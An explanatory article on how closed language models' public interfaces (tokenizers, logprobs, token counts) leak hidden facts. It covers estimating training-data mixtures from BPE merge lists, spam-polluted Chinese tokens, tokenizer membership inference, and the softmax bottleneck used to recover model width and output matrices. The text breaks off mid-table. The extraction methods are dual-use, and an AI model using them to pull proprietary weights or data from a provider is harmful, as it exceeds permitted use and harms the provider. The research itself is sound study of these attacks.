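# What Embedding, Logprob, Tokenizer and Serving Interfaces Reveal About Closed AI Models

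## What closed models hide and what their interfaces expose

A closed language model is one that people can use but not inspect. The company that trained it keeps its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, on its own servers. Customers send text over the internet and get text back. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini mostly work this way. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and inspect them.

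Customers who build software on a closed model want more than text. They also want to know what a request will cost, how confident the model was, or which of ten thousand documents best matches a question. So the companies offer an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses called endpoints where their servers each accept one kind of request, such as generating text or counting tokens. Some of the numbers the servers return come from a step or two before the finished text, and researchers have used them to work out what the companies had chosen not to publish. Following a single request through a model helps show how that can happen.

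### One request, step by step

When a customer sends the words "The cat sat on the", a program called the tokenizer first splits them into tokens, pieces of text that the model reads or writes as one unit. A token can be one character or a whole word. OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red" with a space before it, "Red" with a space before it and "Red" without one are three different tokens. The full list of tokens is called the vocabulary. Each token has a number in it, and from here on the model works only with these numbers.

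Those numbers pass through the bulk of the network, usually a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Out of it comes the hidden state, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes before choosing the next token. The count of entries in that vector is the hidden size, or width. One last weight matrix, the output matrix, then turns the hidden state into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. With W for the output matrix and h for the hidden state:

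logits = W · h

W has one row per token and one column per entry of h. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies that token's row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Papers use different names for W. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) calls it the "softmax matrix" and calls the hidden size the "embedding size". *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls W the "embedding projection matrix".

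Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and the vocabulary has v tokens, then:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Here is a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of two, at a moment when h = (2, 1):

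| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| moon | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The last column holds the logprobs. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and the more negative the number, the less likely the token. Finally, the server chooses a token, typically by a weighted random draw that would pick "mat" about two times in three. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

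In this table, each logprob is the logit minus the same constant, about 3.41. Softmax discards only that constant, so a company that returns logprobs also reveals the exact differences between the logits. For any prompt, the logit for "mat" is the sum of the other two, because the first row of W is the sum of the other rows. The model's three scores therefore depend on only two independent numbers.

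Real models have the same structure on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers, which is why outsiders could recover the hidden sizes of some closed models from their token probabilities.

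### What the companies keep back

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper but disclosed much less about GPT-4. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model as transformer-style, trained on public and licensed text and then fine-tuned with human feedback. The report gave no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

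Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company's main motive for secrecy at the time was competition, because it did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. Carlini and colleagues describe one version of the safety argument, that a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it.

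That year, Google also withheld details of the size and architecture of PaLM 2, a predecessor of Gemini, "from external publication". Carlini and colleagues quote this wording from Google's report on the model.

OpenAI did plan to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Arrangements like this are called structured access, in which a company gives chosen people controlled access to a model or its internals under set conditions.

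The policy has continued with later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hacking ability, alignment and monitoring at length, but its section on data and training is only three short paragraphs. The section describes the datasets as "diverse" and states that OpenAI filtered them and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught the model to reason before answering. The third paragraph is a note about comparing scores with earlier models. The section gives no parameter count, architecture or compute figure.

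Anthropic also discloses little. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets and text from other models. For the preceding versions, *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. The form of disclosure has also changed. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, readers have to assemble the facts about OpenAI's recent models from system cards, launch posts and model pages.

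Regulation has produced one real exception. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a form for the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source of text. It dates its own web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026, and it lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that wrote synthetic training data. This is much more than the company said about GPT-4's data. However, the quantities are coarse. For text, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top bracket, which has no upper limit. The form does not cover the model's size or architecture.

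OpenAI gives a fuller account of its open-weight models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists, for the larger of the two, 36 layers, 116.8 billion parameters, a width of 2,880, a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training run of 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Anyone with the weights could work out most of these figures, so there was little point in hiding them. Nobody can simply read the training data off the weights, and the card describes it only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

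### What the interfaces are for

None of the interfaces in this story is a blunder in itself. Each one does an ordinary job for paying customers.

Companies publish tokenizer libraries because they charge by the token. OpenAI's free library, tiktoken, lets programmers count tokens before sending a prompt. The United States Declaration of Independence, for instance, is 1,695 tokens long. Images, files and descriptions of software tools are hard to count locally, so OpenAI also runs a token-counting endpoint. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* lists the endpoint's purposes as estimating costs, keeping prompts within a model's length limit and sending short requests to faster models.

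Logprobs show a customer how strongly the model favoured its answer. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, uses a model to sort news headlines into four subjects. The model gave a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra a 97% probability of being "Art" and a little over 1% of being "Sports". A customer could accept the confident cases automatically and send the doubtful ones to a person. The guide also covers autocomplete, and checking whether a retrieved document contains enough to answer a question. OpenAI warns that a high-confidence answer can still be wrong. Google promotes much the same uses for Gemini in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*.

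Logit bias, a companion setting to logprobs, lets the user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. In the toy model, adding 2 to the logit of "moon" would bring it level with "mat", at a probability of 0.42 each. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes effectively ban or force a token. A customer might use the setting to keep an unwanted word out of replies.

A text embedding is a vector that an embedding endpoint returns to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with related meanings get vectors that lie close together, which makes embeddings useful for search. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* also lists clustering, recommendation and classification as uses. These vectors come from separate, specialised models and have 1,536 or 3,072 entries by default. A text embedding is therefore not the hidden state of the same company's chat model, although some papers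 use "embedding" for both.

Usage fields give the customer counts of input and output tokens with each reply, and sometimes counts of reasoning tokens and cached tokens. Reasoning tokens are the thinking steps that some models produce internally before they answer. Cached tokens come from prompt caching, in which the server reuses stored computation when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, often at a lower price.

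### Three goals and four routes

Researchers and journalists tend to call everything outsiders learn about a closed model "model stealing". The term covers three goals that have little in common except that they all target closed models.

The mildest form of extraction is learning an attribute, a single fact about the model such as its width or vocabulary size. Knowing the width isn't enough to run the model, but it may still be useful because width often tracks the total number of parameters, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

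Recovering parameters means obtaining some of the weights themselves. How much of the model this gives depends on which weights they are. In gpt-oss-120b, the output matrix has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, which is about 579 million weights, or half of one percent of the model. Someone who recovered such a matrix from a closed model of similar shape would have the weights for its last step but be missing nearly all the earlier ones.

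A closed model's behaviour can be copied without knowing its width, layers or weights. The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, the same answers the company sells. Full lists of token probabilities make richer training material than answers alone. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason most APIs return only a few probabilities per token, though they think the size and cost of the full lists are the more likely reason.

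Carlini and colleagues use an older distinction, independent of this one, between accuracy and fidelity attacks. The goal of an accuracy attack is a copy that performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, while the goal of a fidelity attack is a copy that gives the same output for every input. Distillation generally belongs to the first kind, which is probably the larger commercial threat because a rival needs a product that works and doesn't need an exact replica.

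How the information gets out also determines how far to trust it. The simplest route is publication, where the company releases a component that anyone can read. Algebra on outputs relies on exact relations, like the equation the scores had to obey in the toy table, and its results are close to exact if the model has the assumed structure. Statistical inference uses correlations found in other models to make estimates about the hidden one, and these can be badly off if the hidden model differs from the others. A side channel is information carried by how a system behaves, such as its response time, rather than by its answer. It depends on the servers and software around the model at least as much as on the model itself.

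For the last two routes the table below uses work that Carlini and colleagues cite, by Gao (2021) and by Wei and colleagues (2020).

| Route | Example | What came out | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss tokenizer, an extension of the one in GPT-4o | The vocabulary | Attribute |
| Algebra on outputs | Carlini and colleagues on two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage | The output matrix, up to a change of coordinates | Parameters |
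| Statistical inference | Gao's comparison of benchmark scores with those of models of known size | Estimates of model size | Attribute |
| Side channel | Wei and colleagues, from a program on the same server as the model | The sizes of the hidden layers | Attribute |

The table has no row for copying behaviour because distillation can work with only ordinary answers. The first row is also a simplification. OpenAI published the vocabulary but not the text used to build it, and a tokenizer supports only statistical inferences about that text.

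## What a published tokenizer says about training data

A tokenizer keeps traces of its training text because a program builds the vocabulary from how often sequences occur in that text. The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. The program splits the text into words and the words into bytes, the units in which computers store text. (A plain English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three.) The program then counts every pair of neighbouring units, merges the most frequent pair into a new token and records the merge in a list. It repeats this with the new token in place until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

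Suppose the whole training text is the word "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" four times. The pair "he" occurs 11 times, "th" 7 times and "en" 6 times, so the first merge makes "he". In the recount, t comes before "he" 7 times and n comes after it 6 times, so the second merge makes "the". Now take a text from a poultry magazine that has the same words but uses "hen" nine times. The first merge is still "he", but the second is now "hen", because n follows "he" 11 times. Someone who sees only the two merge lists can tell which text used "hen" more often.

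A company that releases a working tokenizer also reveals the order in which it learned its merges, because the tokenizer applies them in that order to split new text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Mixture Inference* that the vocabulary alone is enough to recover the order, as long as the tokens are numbered in the order they were created. They also considered whether a company could hide the order by shuffling the merge list before release. This mostly wouldn't work, because a shuffled tokenizer would split familiar words in unfamiliar ways and never use some of its tokens.

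Some merges are easy to trace to code in the training data. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, which is how lines end in many programming languages. An older Claude tokenizer forms "self", a common word in Python code, within its first 50 merges.

### From an order to proportions

Hayase and colleagues used such hints to estimate what percentage of a tokenizer's training text came from each of a set of categories, such as English, French and code. They call this task data mixture inference. Their method starts from the fact that each merge joined the pair of tokens that was most frequent at that point in the tokenizer's training.

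Suppose a tokenizer's training text was a mixture of English and code in unknown proportions. Public samples of both are easy to find. In an invented example, counting pairs in equal amounts of each gives these figures (`\n` stands for a line break):

| Pair | Count per unit of English | Count per unit of code |
|---|---|---|
| `;\n` | 0 | 500 |
| `th` | 900 | 200 |
| `()` | 0 | 425 |

Call the English share e, so that code makes up 1 − e. The tokenizer merged `;\n` before `th`, so `;\n` must have been at least as frequent in the mixture:

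500(1 − e) ≥ 900e + 200(1 − e)

This simplifies to 300 ≥ 1,200e, so English was at most 25% of the text. The tokenizer also merged `th` before `()`:

900e + 200(1 − e) ≥ 425(1 − e)

This simplifies to 1,125e ≥ 225, so English was at least 20%. The two comparisons together confine the answer to a range of five percentage points. Comparing `;\n` with `()` doesn't narrow it further, because both occur only in code and 500 is greater than 425 whatever the mixture. A real merge list contains tens of thousands of merges, each chosen over many other candidate pairs, and together these comparisons can make the range very narrow.

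With more categories the inequality has the same form. Let αᵢ be the share of category i, and let cᵢ(p) be the count of pair p in a sample of that category after all the earlier merges. If m is the pair that the tokenizer merged next, then for every other pair p:

α₁c₁(m) + α₂c₂(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p)

With real text, some of these inequalities contradict each other, because the public samples never exactly match the text that the company used. If the code sample above had 600 instances of `()` instead of 425, the second inequality would require at least 31% English, while the first would still allow no more than 25%. Hayase and colleagues therefore let each inequality fall short by some amount and find the shares that minimize the total shortfall. This is a linear program, a problem in which everything is a weighted sum, and standard software can solve it. The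 full program for a large vocabulary would be too large to solve directly, so they start from a guess, add only the inequalities that the guess violates, and solve again, repeating until none are violated. Solving for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

### Tests with known answers

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves on known mixtures of data. For each setting they trained 100 tokenizers, each on 10 gigabytes of text, with between 5 and 112 categories in random proportions. They compared their estimates with random guesses and with two simpler methods. One is based on how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category. The other assigns each token to the category where it is most common and counts the tokens.

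They report the results as mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these into the typical error, in percentage points, for one category's share.

| Mixture | Random guess | Better of the two simple methods | Hayase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
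| Web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

Random guesses seem accurate with 112 languages only because each language's share is tiny. The last row is the hardest case because books and encyclopedia articles contain mostly the same words at slightly different rates, whereas French and Finnish have different words.

In these tests, the samples came from the same sources as the tokenizers' training text, an advantage outsiders don't have with a company's tokenizer. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but took their counts from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. That is still far below the 12 points from guessing, and it is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy on commercial tokenizers. They also hid up to 50 of the 112 languages from the solver. The estimates for the remaining languages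 got worse as the hidden languages made up more of the text, but stayed much better than chance.

### What the commercial tokenizers contained

Hayase and colleagues then ran the method on tokenizers from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and the open GPT-NeoX project. The categories were code, four kinds of English and 111 other languages. Some of their estimates follow, as percentages of each tokenizer's training text.

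| Tokenizer | Code | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 99.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (also GPT-4) | 62.6 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 28.2 | 39.0 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5 | 38.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemma (Google's open models) | 25.9 | 45.7 | 28.4 |

The GPT-2 row is a check, since OpenAI filtered that model's data to keep only English. GPT-NeoX is another, because its tokenizer was trained on the Pile, a public collection. The estimate for GPT-NeoX was 44% web pages, 26% books, 15% code, 12% academic text and 3% other languages. This broadly agrees with the Pile's contents, although the categories don't correspond exactly.

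The percentages for the closed models had not been public. OpenAI had presented GPT-4o as better at languages other than English, and the tokenizer suggests how much the company increased their share of the training text. The non-English share is twelve times that of GPT-3.5, and 68 languages each make up at least 0.1% of the text. French is the most common non-English language at 2.9%, just ahead of Russian and Spanish, while Chinese makes up only 0.8%.

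The Claude figures apply to a tokenizer that Anthropic published for its first two generations of models. More than half of the text it was trained on was code, and less than 4% was in languages other than English. Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as stronger in other languages and switched to a closed tokenizer for it. Hayase and colleagues think the small share of non-English text in the old tokenizer's training data probably explains the switch.

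The study estimated that books made up 7% to 26% of each tokenizer's training data, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that developers may favour books because the vocabulary is more standard than on the web. But the method was weakest at telling kinds of English apart, even with perfectly matched samples, so an estimate of 7% books is much less reliable than one of 39% non-English text.

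Merges that a developer adds by hand can also mislead. The first 1,395 merges in Gemma's list are all runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces, and someone seems to have added them deliberately. Hayase and colleagues had to remove them before their analysis.

### Tokenizer data and model data

These percentages describe the text used to train the tokenizer. People usually want to know about the much larger body of text used to train the model, which a company can choose separately.

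The training data of a tokenizer and its model can appear to differ greatly, as with LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name. Meta reported that 82% of the model's training data came from Common Crawl and a cleaned-up version of it, and 4.5% from books. The estimate for the tokenizer's data is 11% web pages and 23% books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different selection with more books. However, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA's tokenizer among those that companies trained on the model's own data. If that is right, the estimate must be badly off. LLaMA's tokenizer starts from characters instead of bytes, which makes it harder to analyse, but in a controlled test with ten languages this raised the typical error only to about 0.9 points, which is much too small to explain the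 gap. The estimate agrees well with Meta's account of the languages. Code and the 20 languages that Meta named make up 95.7% of the estimated text, and Chinese, Arabic and Hindi each make up 0.0%.

Developers have reasons to use different language proportions in the tokenizer's training data and the model's. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 language models with 54 tokenizers and note that a language's shares of the two datasets "need not coincide" in practice. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's data always made the models worse at that language, and the effect tended to be larger for languages with little model data. A developer might therefore give these small languages extra weight in the tokenizer's data. Yet the models got worse at small languages when the tokenizer's data weighted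 all languages equally. So an outsider can't assume that companies give small languages more weight in the tokenizer's data than in the model's, or less.

Developers can also copy a vocabulary from another company. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are GPT-3.5's, in the same order, and Meta added 27,744 of its own. Analysing the top of that list would therefore describe OpenAI's data, not Meta's. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the additions, which came from text that was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code. According to Tong and colleagues, the Chinese model ChatGLM's tokenizer was also taken from OpenAI.

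Companies also reuse their own tokenizers. GPT-3 used GPT-2's, and GPT-4 used GPT-3.5's. OpenAI made the GPT-4o tokenizer in 2024 and was still using its vocabulary for GPT-5 in August 2025, so the vocabulary doesn't reflect anything OpenAI added to its training data in between. Hayase and colleagues call a tokenizer a leading indicator of the developer's priorities, since companies often design one with future models in mind. The 39% for GPT-4o therefore seems to be better evidence that OpenAI wanted a vocabulary that worked in many languages than that 39% of the model's training data was in languages other than English.

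The researcher also chooses the categories, and the method can only divide text among those. It treated code as a single category. If a company used a kind of text that fit none of the categories, the solver would divide it among whichever ones looked similar.

### Glitch tokens and Chinese spam

A single token can reveal a difference between the text used to train a tokenizer and the text used to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's training text gets its own token. If that string is rare in the model's training text, the model learns little about how to use the token. It may then be a glitch token, which causes erratic or nonsensical output when it appears in a prompt. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote about in 2023.

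GPT-4o supplied a much larger batch. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) recounts a 2024 report by the journalist Zeyi Yang that spam, pornography and gambling had polluted the model's Chinese tokens. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, took this as a sign that OpenAI had not cleaned its Chinese text properly. Yang also picked out "socialism with Chinese characteristics" from the remaining tokens, which points to state media as another source.

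In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts in fields including linguistics, sociology and computer science reviewed the more than 1,600 GPT-4o tokens that are longer than two Chinese characters. They labelled 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Their definition is broad enough to include harmless phrases such as "watch online", but 459 of the tokens relate to gambling and 219 to adult content, together about 41% of all the tokens reviewed. The vocabulary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share has no polluted tokens, and DeepSeek's has 17, or 0.17% of its long Chinese tokens.

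One page in mC4, a public collection of web text, suggests how the phrases get into the tokenizer's vocabulary. The page is from a Chinese news site and is mostly ordinary news, but it has spam at the top and bottom, and one gambling phrase appears 67 times. A filter that judged the page by its main text might well let it through, and BPE would then count every repetition of the phrase.

Many of these tokens behave like glitch tokens. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones. It could repeat 96% of the normal tokens and 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary, repeated all of the same phrases, presumably because its tokenizer splits them into ordinary pieces. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's failures to the spam being present in the first stage of training but largely absent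 from the later ones.

They then estimated how much spam the data contained. In most languages a word's frequency falls in a regular way with its rank, and token numbers follow roughly the same pattern, so a token's number roughly indicates how often it occurred. The name of one Japanese adult-film performer, written in Chinese, is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues estimated from this number that web pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the data. They also calculated that her name occurred 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello".

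Two checks support the general approach. For mC4, the researchers estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, and the true figure was 2.14%. When they mixed pages about the performer into the Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, her name became token 181,497, close to its original number. But it is unclear what the 0.5% is a share of. The paper describes it in one place as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data, but the second check used it as a share of the whole mixture, which was mainly English. If Chinese makes up 0.8% of the tokenizer's training text, as Hayase and colleagues estimate, the two readings differ by a factor of more than 100. The researchers say they can't verify the figure without OpenAI's data.

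A later paper with the same first author, *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single frequency curve with several and weights them by how well nearby tokens fit. In tests on known corpora, the older technique had an average error of 17% when only the language differed and 29% when the subject matter differed. The newer technique averaged 6% and 15%, and its best settings got down to 3%. These errors are for estimates of the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's, according to a footnote in the paper.

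### What gpt-oss adds

Outsiders can see the unusual tokens in a closed model's tokenizer but not how training affected them. The open-weight gpt-oss models are a partial workaround, because they use GPT-4o's tokenizer with some extra tokens for marking up chats.

The first weight matrix in a language model has one row per token, the vector that represents that token at the model's input. (These rows are often called token embeddings, but they are different from the text embeddings that an endpoint returns.) In gpt-oss, about 936 of the 201,088 rows have lengths, or norms, of around 2, while the longest exceed 200. Most of the short rows belong to placeholders that OpenAI reserved for special purposes, or to bytes that ordinary text rarely or never contains. Many training methods shrink all weights slightly at every step, so these rows are most likely short because their tokens never occurred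 in training and nothing offset the shrinkage.

Among the non-English tokens, Chinese gambling slogans and names of adult sites have some of the longest rows in the matrix, as do fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Nobody would expect long rows for tokens that never appeared in training, and there is no settled explanation. Row length is an ambiguous signal in any case, because it depends on the starting values, the shrinking during training and the kind of text a token appears in. OpenAI's model card counts 1.16 billion weights for the model's first and last steps together, twice the size of the output matrix, so gpt-oss has a separate matrix for each step. Some models use a single matrix for both, which mixes two influences on each row.

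The better evidence about closed models comes from their answers. In September 2025, GPT-5, its two smaller versions and the two gpt-oss models each made four attempts to translate each of 50 Chinese tokens with high-norm embeddings. All five models correctly translated a phrase meaning roughly "watch explicit videos free" at least half the time, but failed every time on several lottery slogans. Claude 4, tested for comparison, translated everything correctly, so the phrases are not especially hard.

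A correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred somewhere in the model's training text, because otherwise its row would carry no meaning. So GPT-5 had very probably seen the phrase, but the translation doesn't show where. The tokens that the models could translate tended to get more search results on GitHub, the code-sharing site, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. Some of those results are spam, but others are lists of terms for moderators to block. GPT-5 may have learned the phrase from a blocklist without ever seeing a page of the site where the phrase originated.

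For studying GPT-4o and GPT-5, gpt-oss is mainly useful for identifying which tokens are worth investigating, because its odd tokens exist in those models too. Its embedding row lengths come from its own training run, and GPT-5's rows remain on OpenAI's servers. None of this reveals GPT-5's size, its architecture or the proportions of its training data.

### Testing for a particular source

A publisher or website owner may care less about proportions than about whether the company used their text. Trying to find out from the outside is called membership inference. Most research on it uses the model's outputs, including logprobs. These tests are hard to evaluate because researchers need models whose training data they know, and training a large model costs far too much, while training a tokenizer takes about a minute and a half.

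Tong and colleagues used that difference to try to tell, from a tokenizer's vocabulary alone, which websites it was trained on. They took about 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites and trained target tokenizers on a random half of the sites. In their best test, they trained more tokenizers with and without a given site, found the tokens that tended to appear only when the site was included, and looked for those tokens in the target's vocabulary.

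A test's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random site from the training text above a random site from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The best test scored 0.693 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 with 200,000, about the size of GPT-4o's. Larger vocabularies have more room for rare strings. Sites with 800 to 1,200 pages were easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.882.

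The test detected 35% of included sites at a false positive rate of 1%. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of inclusion, since it is about 35 times as likely for an included site as for an excluded one. A negative result is only weak evidence of exclusion because the test misses 65% of included sites.

Comparing the order of the merges did no better than guessing, which seems odd given the success of Hayase and colleagues. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) offer an explanation in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. If a string needs 1,000 occurrences to get into the vocabulary, one that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere will get in whether or not the text included a certain website, so its presence is not evidence about the site. A string that occurs 700 times elsewhere and 400 times on the site will get in only if the site was included. The useful evidence is therefore whether the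 vocabulary contains such rare strings. Merge order mostly reflects the text as a whole, so it is informative about the share of French or code but nearly useless for detecting one website among thousands.

Jain and colleagues built a test on this idea. It has a higher AUC than the earlier test and requires training far fewer tokenizers for comparison, but with small vocabularies it sometimes does worse at very low false-alarm rates.

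A company could respond by deleting rare tokens before release. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, deleting every token with fewer than 64 occurrences lowered the test's AUC from 0.771 to 0.717 and made the tokenizer about 1% less efficient on code. Jain and colleagues tried this and several other defences against a tester who knows about them, and none reduced the test to chance performance at the vocabulary sizes companies use. Deleting rare tokens also leaves its own trace, because the affected words then break into more pieces.

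It is less clear how well this carries over to commercial tokenizers. Tong and colleagues could test only tokenizers they had trained themselves, because the companies don't say which sites they used. Their method also assumes that the tester can sample from the same pool of text as the company. The experiments were designed to meet this assumption, but it is less plausible for a company that mixes web pages with licensed and private data. Commercial vocabularies do at least contain the kind of material the method needs. They differ a good deal from one another, and OpenAI's include a piece of one Reddit user's name.

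### Who still publishes a tokenizer

All of these methods need the vocabulary, and some companies no longer provide it. OpenAI's tiktoken library includes the tokenizers for gpt-oss, GPT-4o and earlier models. Companies that release open-weight models, such as Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), have to release the tokenizers too, because nobody could run the models without them.

Among the leading companies, only Anthropic and Google have not made their tokenizers public, according to *The African Language Tax* (June 2026), a study of what tokenization costs people who write in African languages. It therefore leaves Claude's and Gemini's out of the 11 tokenizers it covers. However, Tong and colleagues list Gemini's tokenizer as downloadable and cite a tool that Google released in 2024 for counting Gemini tokens locally. The two papers may refer to different versions, since Tong and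 colleagues were discussing Gemini 1.5. Google's open Gemma models also use a subset of the Gemini vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues guess that Google simply truncated the Gemini list, in which case their Gemma estimates would also hold for Gemini.

Claude and Gemini customers have token-counting endpoints instead, like the one OpenAI runs alongside its public library. These endpoints return only a count, without showing where the text was split, which tokens the vocabulary contains, or the order in which the tokenizer learned them. That isn't enough for data mixture inference, which works from the merge list, or for the membership tests, which look for particular tokens. *The African Language Tax* objects that, without the vocabulary, nobody outside the companies can check the count that customers pay for.

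## How token probabilities revealed a model's width and last layer

A tokenizer runs before the model, so a published vocabulary is evidence about text but reveals little about the model itself. Token probabilities come from the model's final step, and in early 2024 two teams independently used them to measure the hidden sizes of commercial models. One team also recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates. Both teams relied on a fact from linear algebra that researchers had discussed since 2017, mostly as a possible weakness in how language models predict text.

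### The softmax bottleneck

A model computes all its scores from the same few thousand numbers, so it can't produce most conceivable lists of scores. The lists it can produce form a subspace, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a flat sheet in a room.

More exactly, a model with hidden size d and a vocabulary of v tokens, where v is much larger than d, can only produce logit vectors in a subspace of at most d dimensions. The proof takes two lines. Let w₁ to w_d be the columns of the output matrix W:

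1. logits = W · h = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d
2. Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same d vectors, and the weighted sums of d vectors fill at most d dimensions.

Take a model with four tokens and a hidden size of two, whose output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three hidden states give these logits:

| Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
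|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The third list of scores is the sum of the first two, because (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1) and multiplication by W preserves sums. Some lists are impossible. For instance, no hidden state gives (1, 2, 3, 1), because the first two scores are only possible if the hidden state is (1, 2), which makes the fourth score 0.

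Suppose someone sees only the scores, not W or the hidden states. The first two lists of scores are independent, but every later list is a combination of them, so the observer can conclude that the hidden size is two. The number of independent lists in a collection is called its rank. In a model with a hidden size of 2,048, the rank rises with each new output until it reaches 2,048 and then stays there.

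Yang, Dai and colleagues named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), where their concern was accuracy. They argued that the next word depends on context in so many ways that the true probabilities of a natural language probably don't fit into a few hundred dimensions, a typical hidden size at the time. To avoid the limit, they averaged several softmaxes in the final step. This design predicted text better than the ordinary one on several standard tests.

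Almost all large language models still use the ordinary design. Recent theory suggests that the limit harms them less than Yang and colleagues feared. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a hidden size of two is in principle enough to get the single most likely token right and give its probability to any desired precision, and the harm occurs in training instead. So the bottleneck mainly constrains the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which customers rarely see, and developers have had little reason to remove it to improve answers.

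### From logits to logprobs

APIs return logprobs, and the argument so far was about logits. Within one output, each logprob is the logit minus a constant, but the constant changes from one output to the next. In the example the three constants are 3.44, 5.42 and 7.19, which gives these logprobs:

| Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
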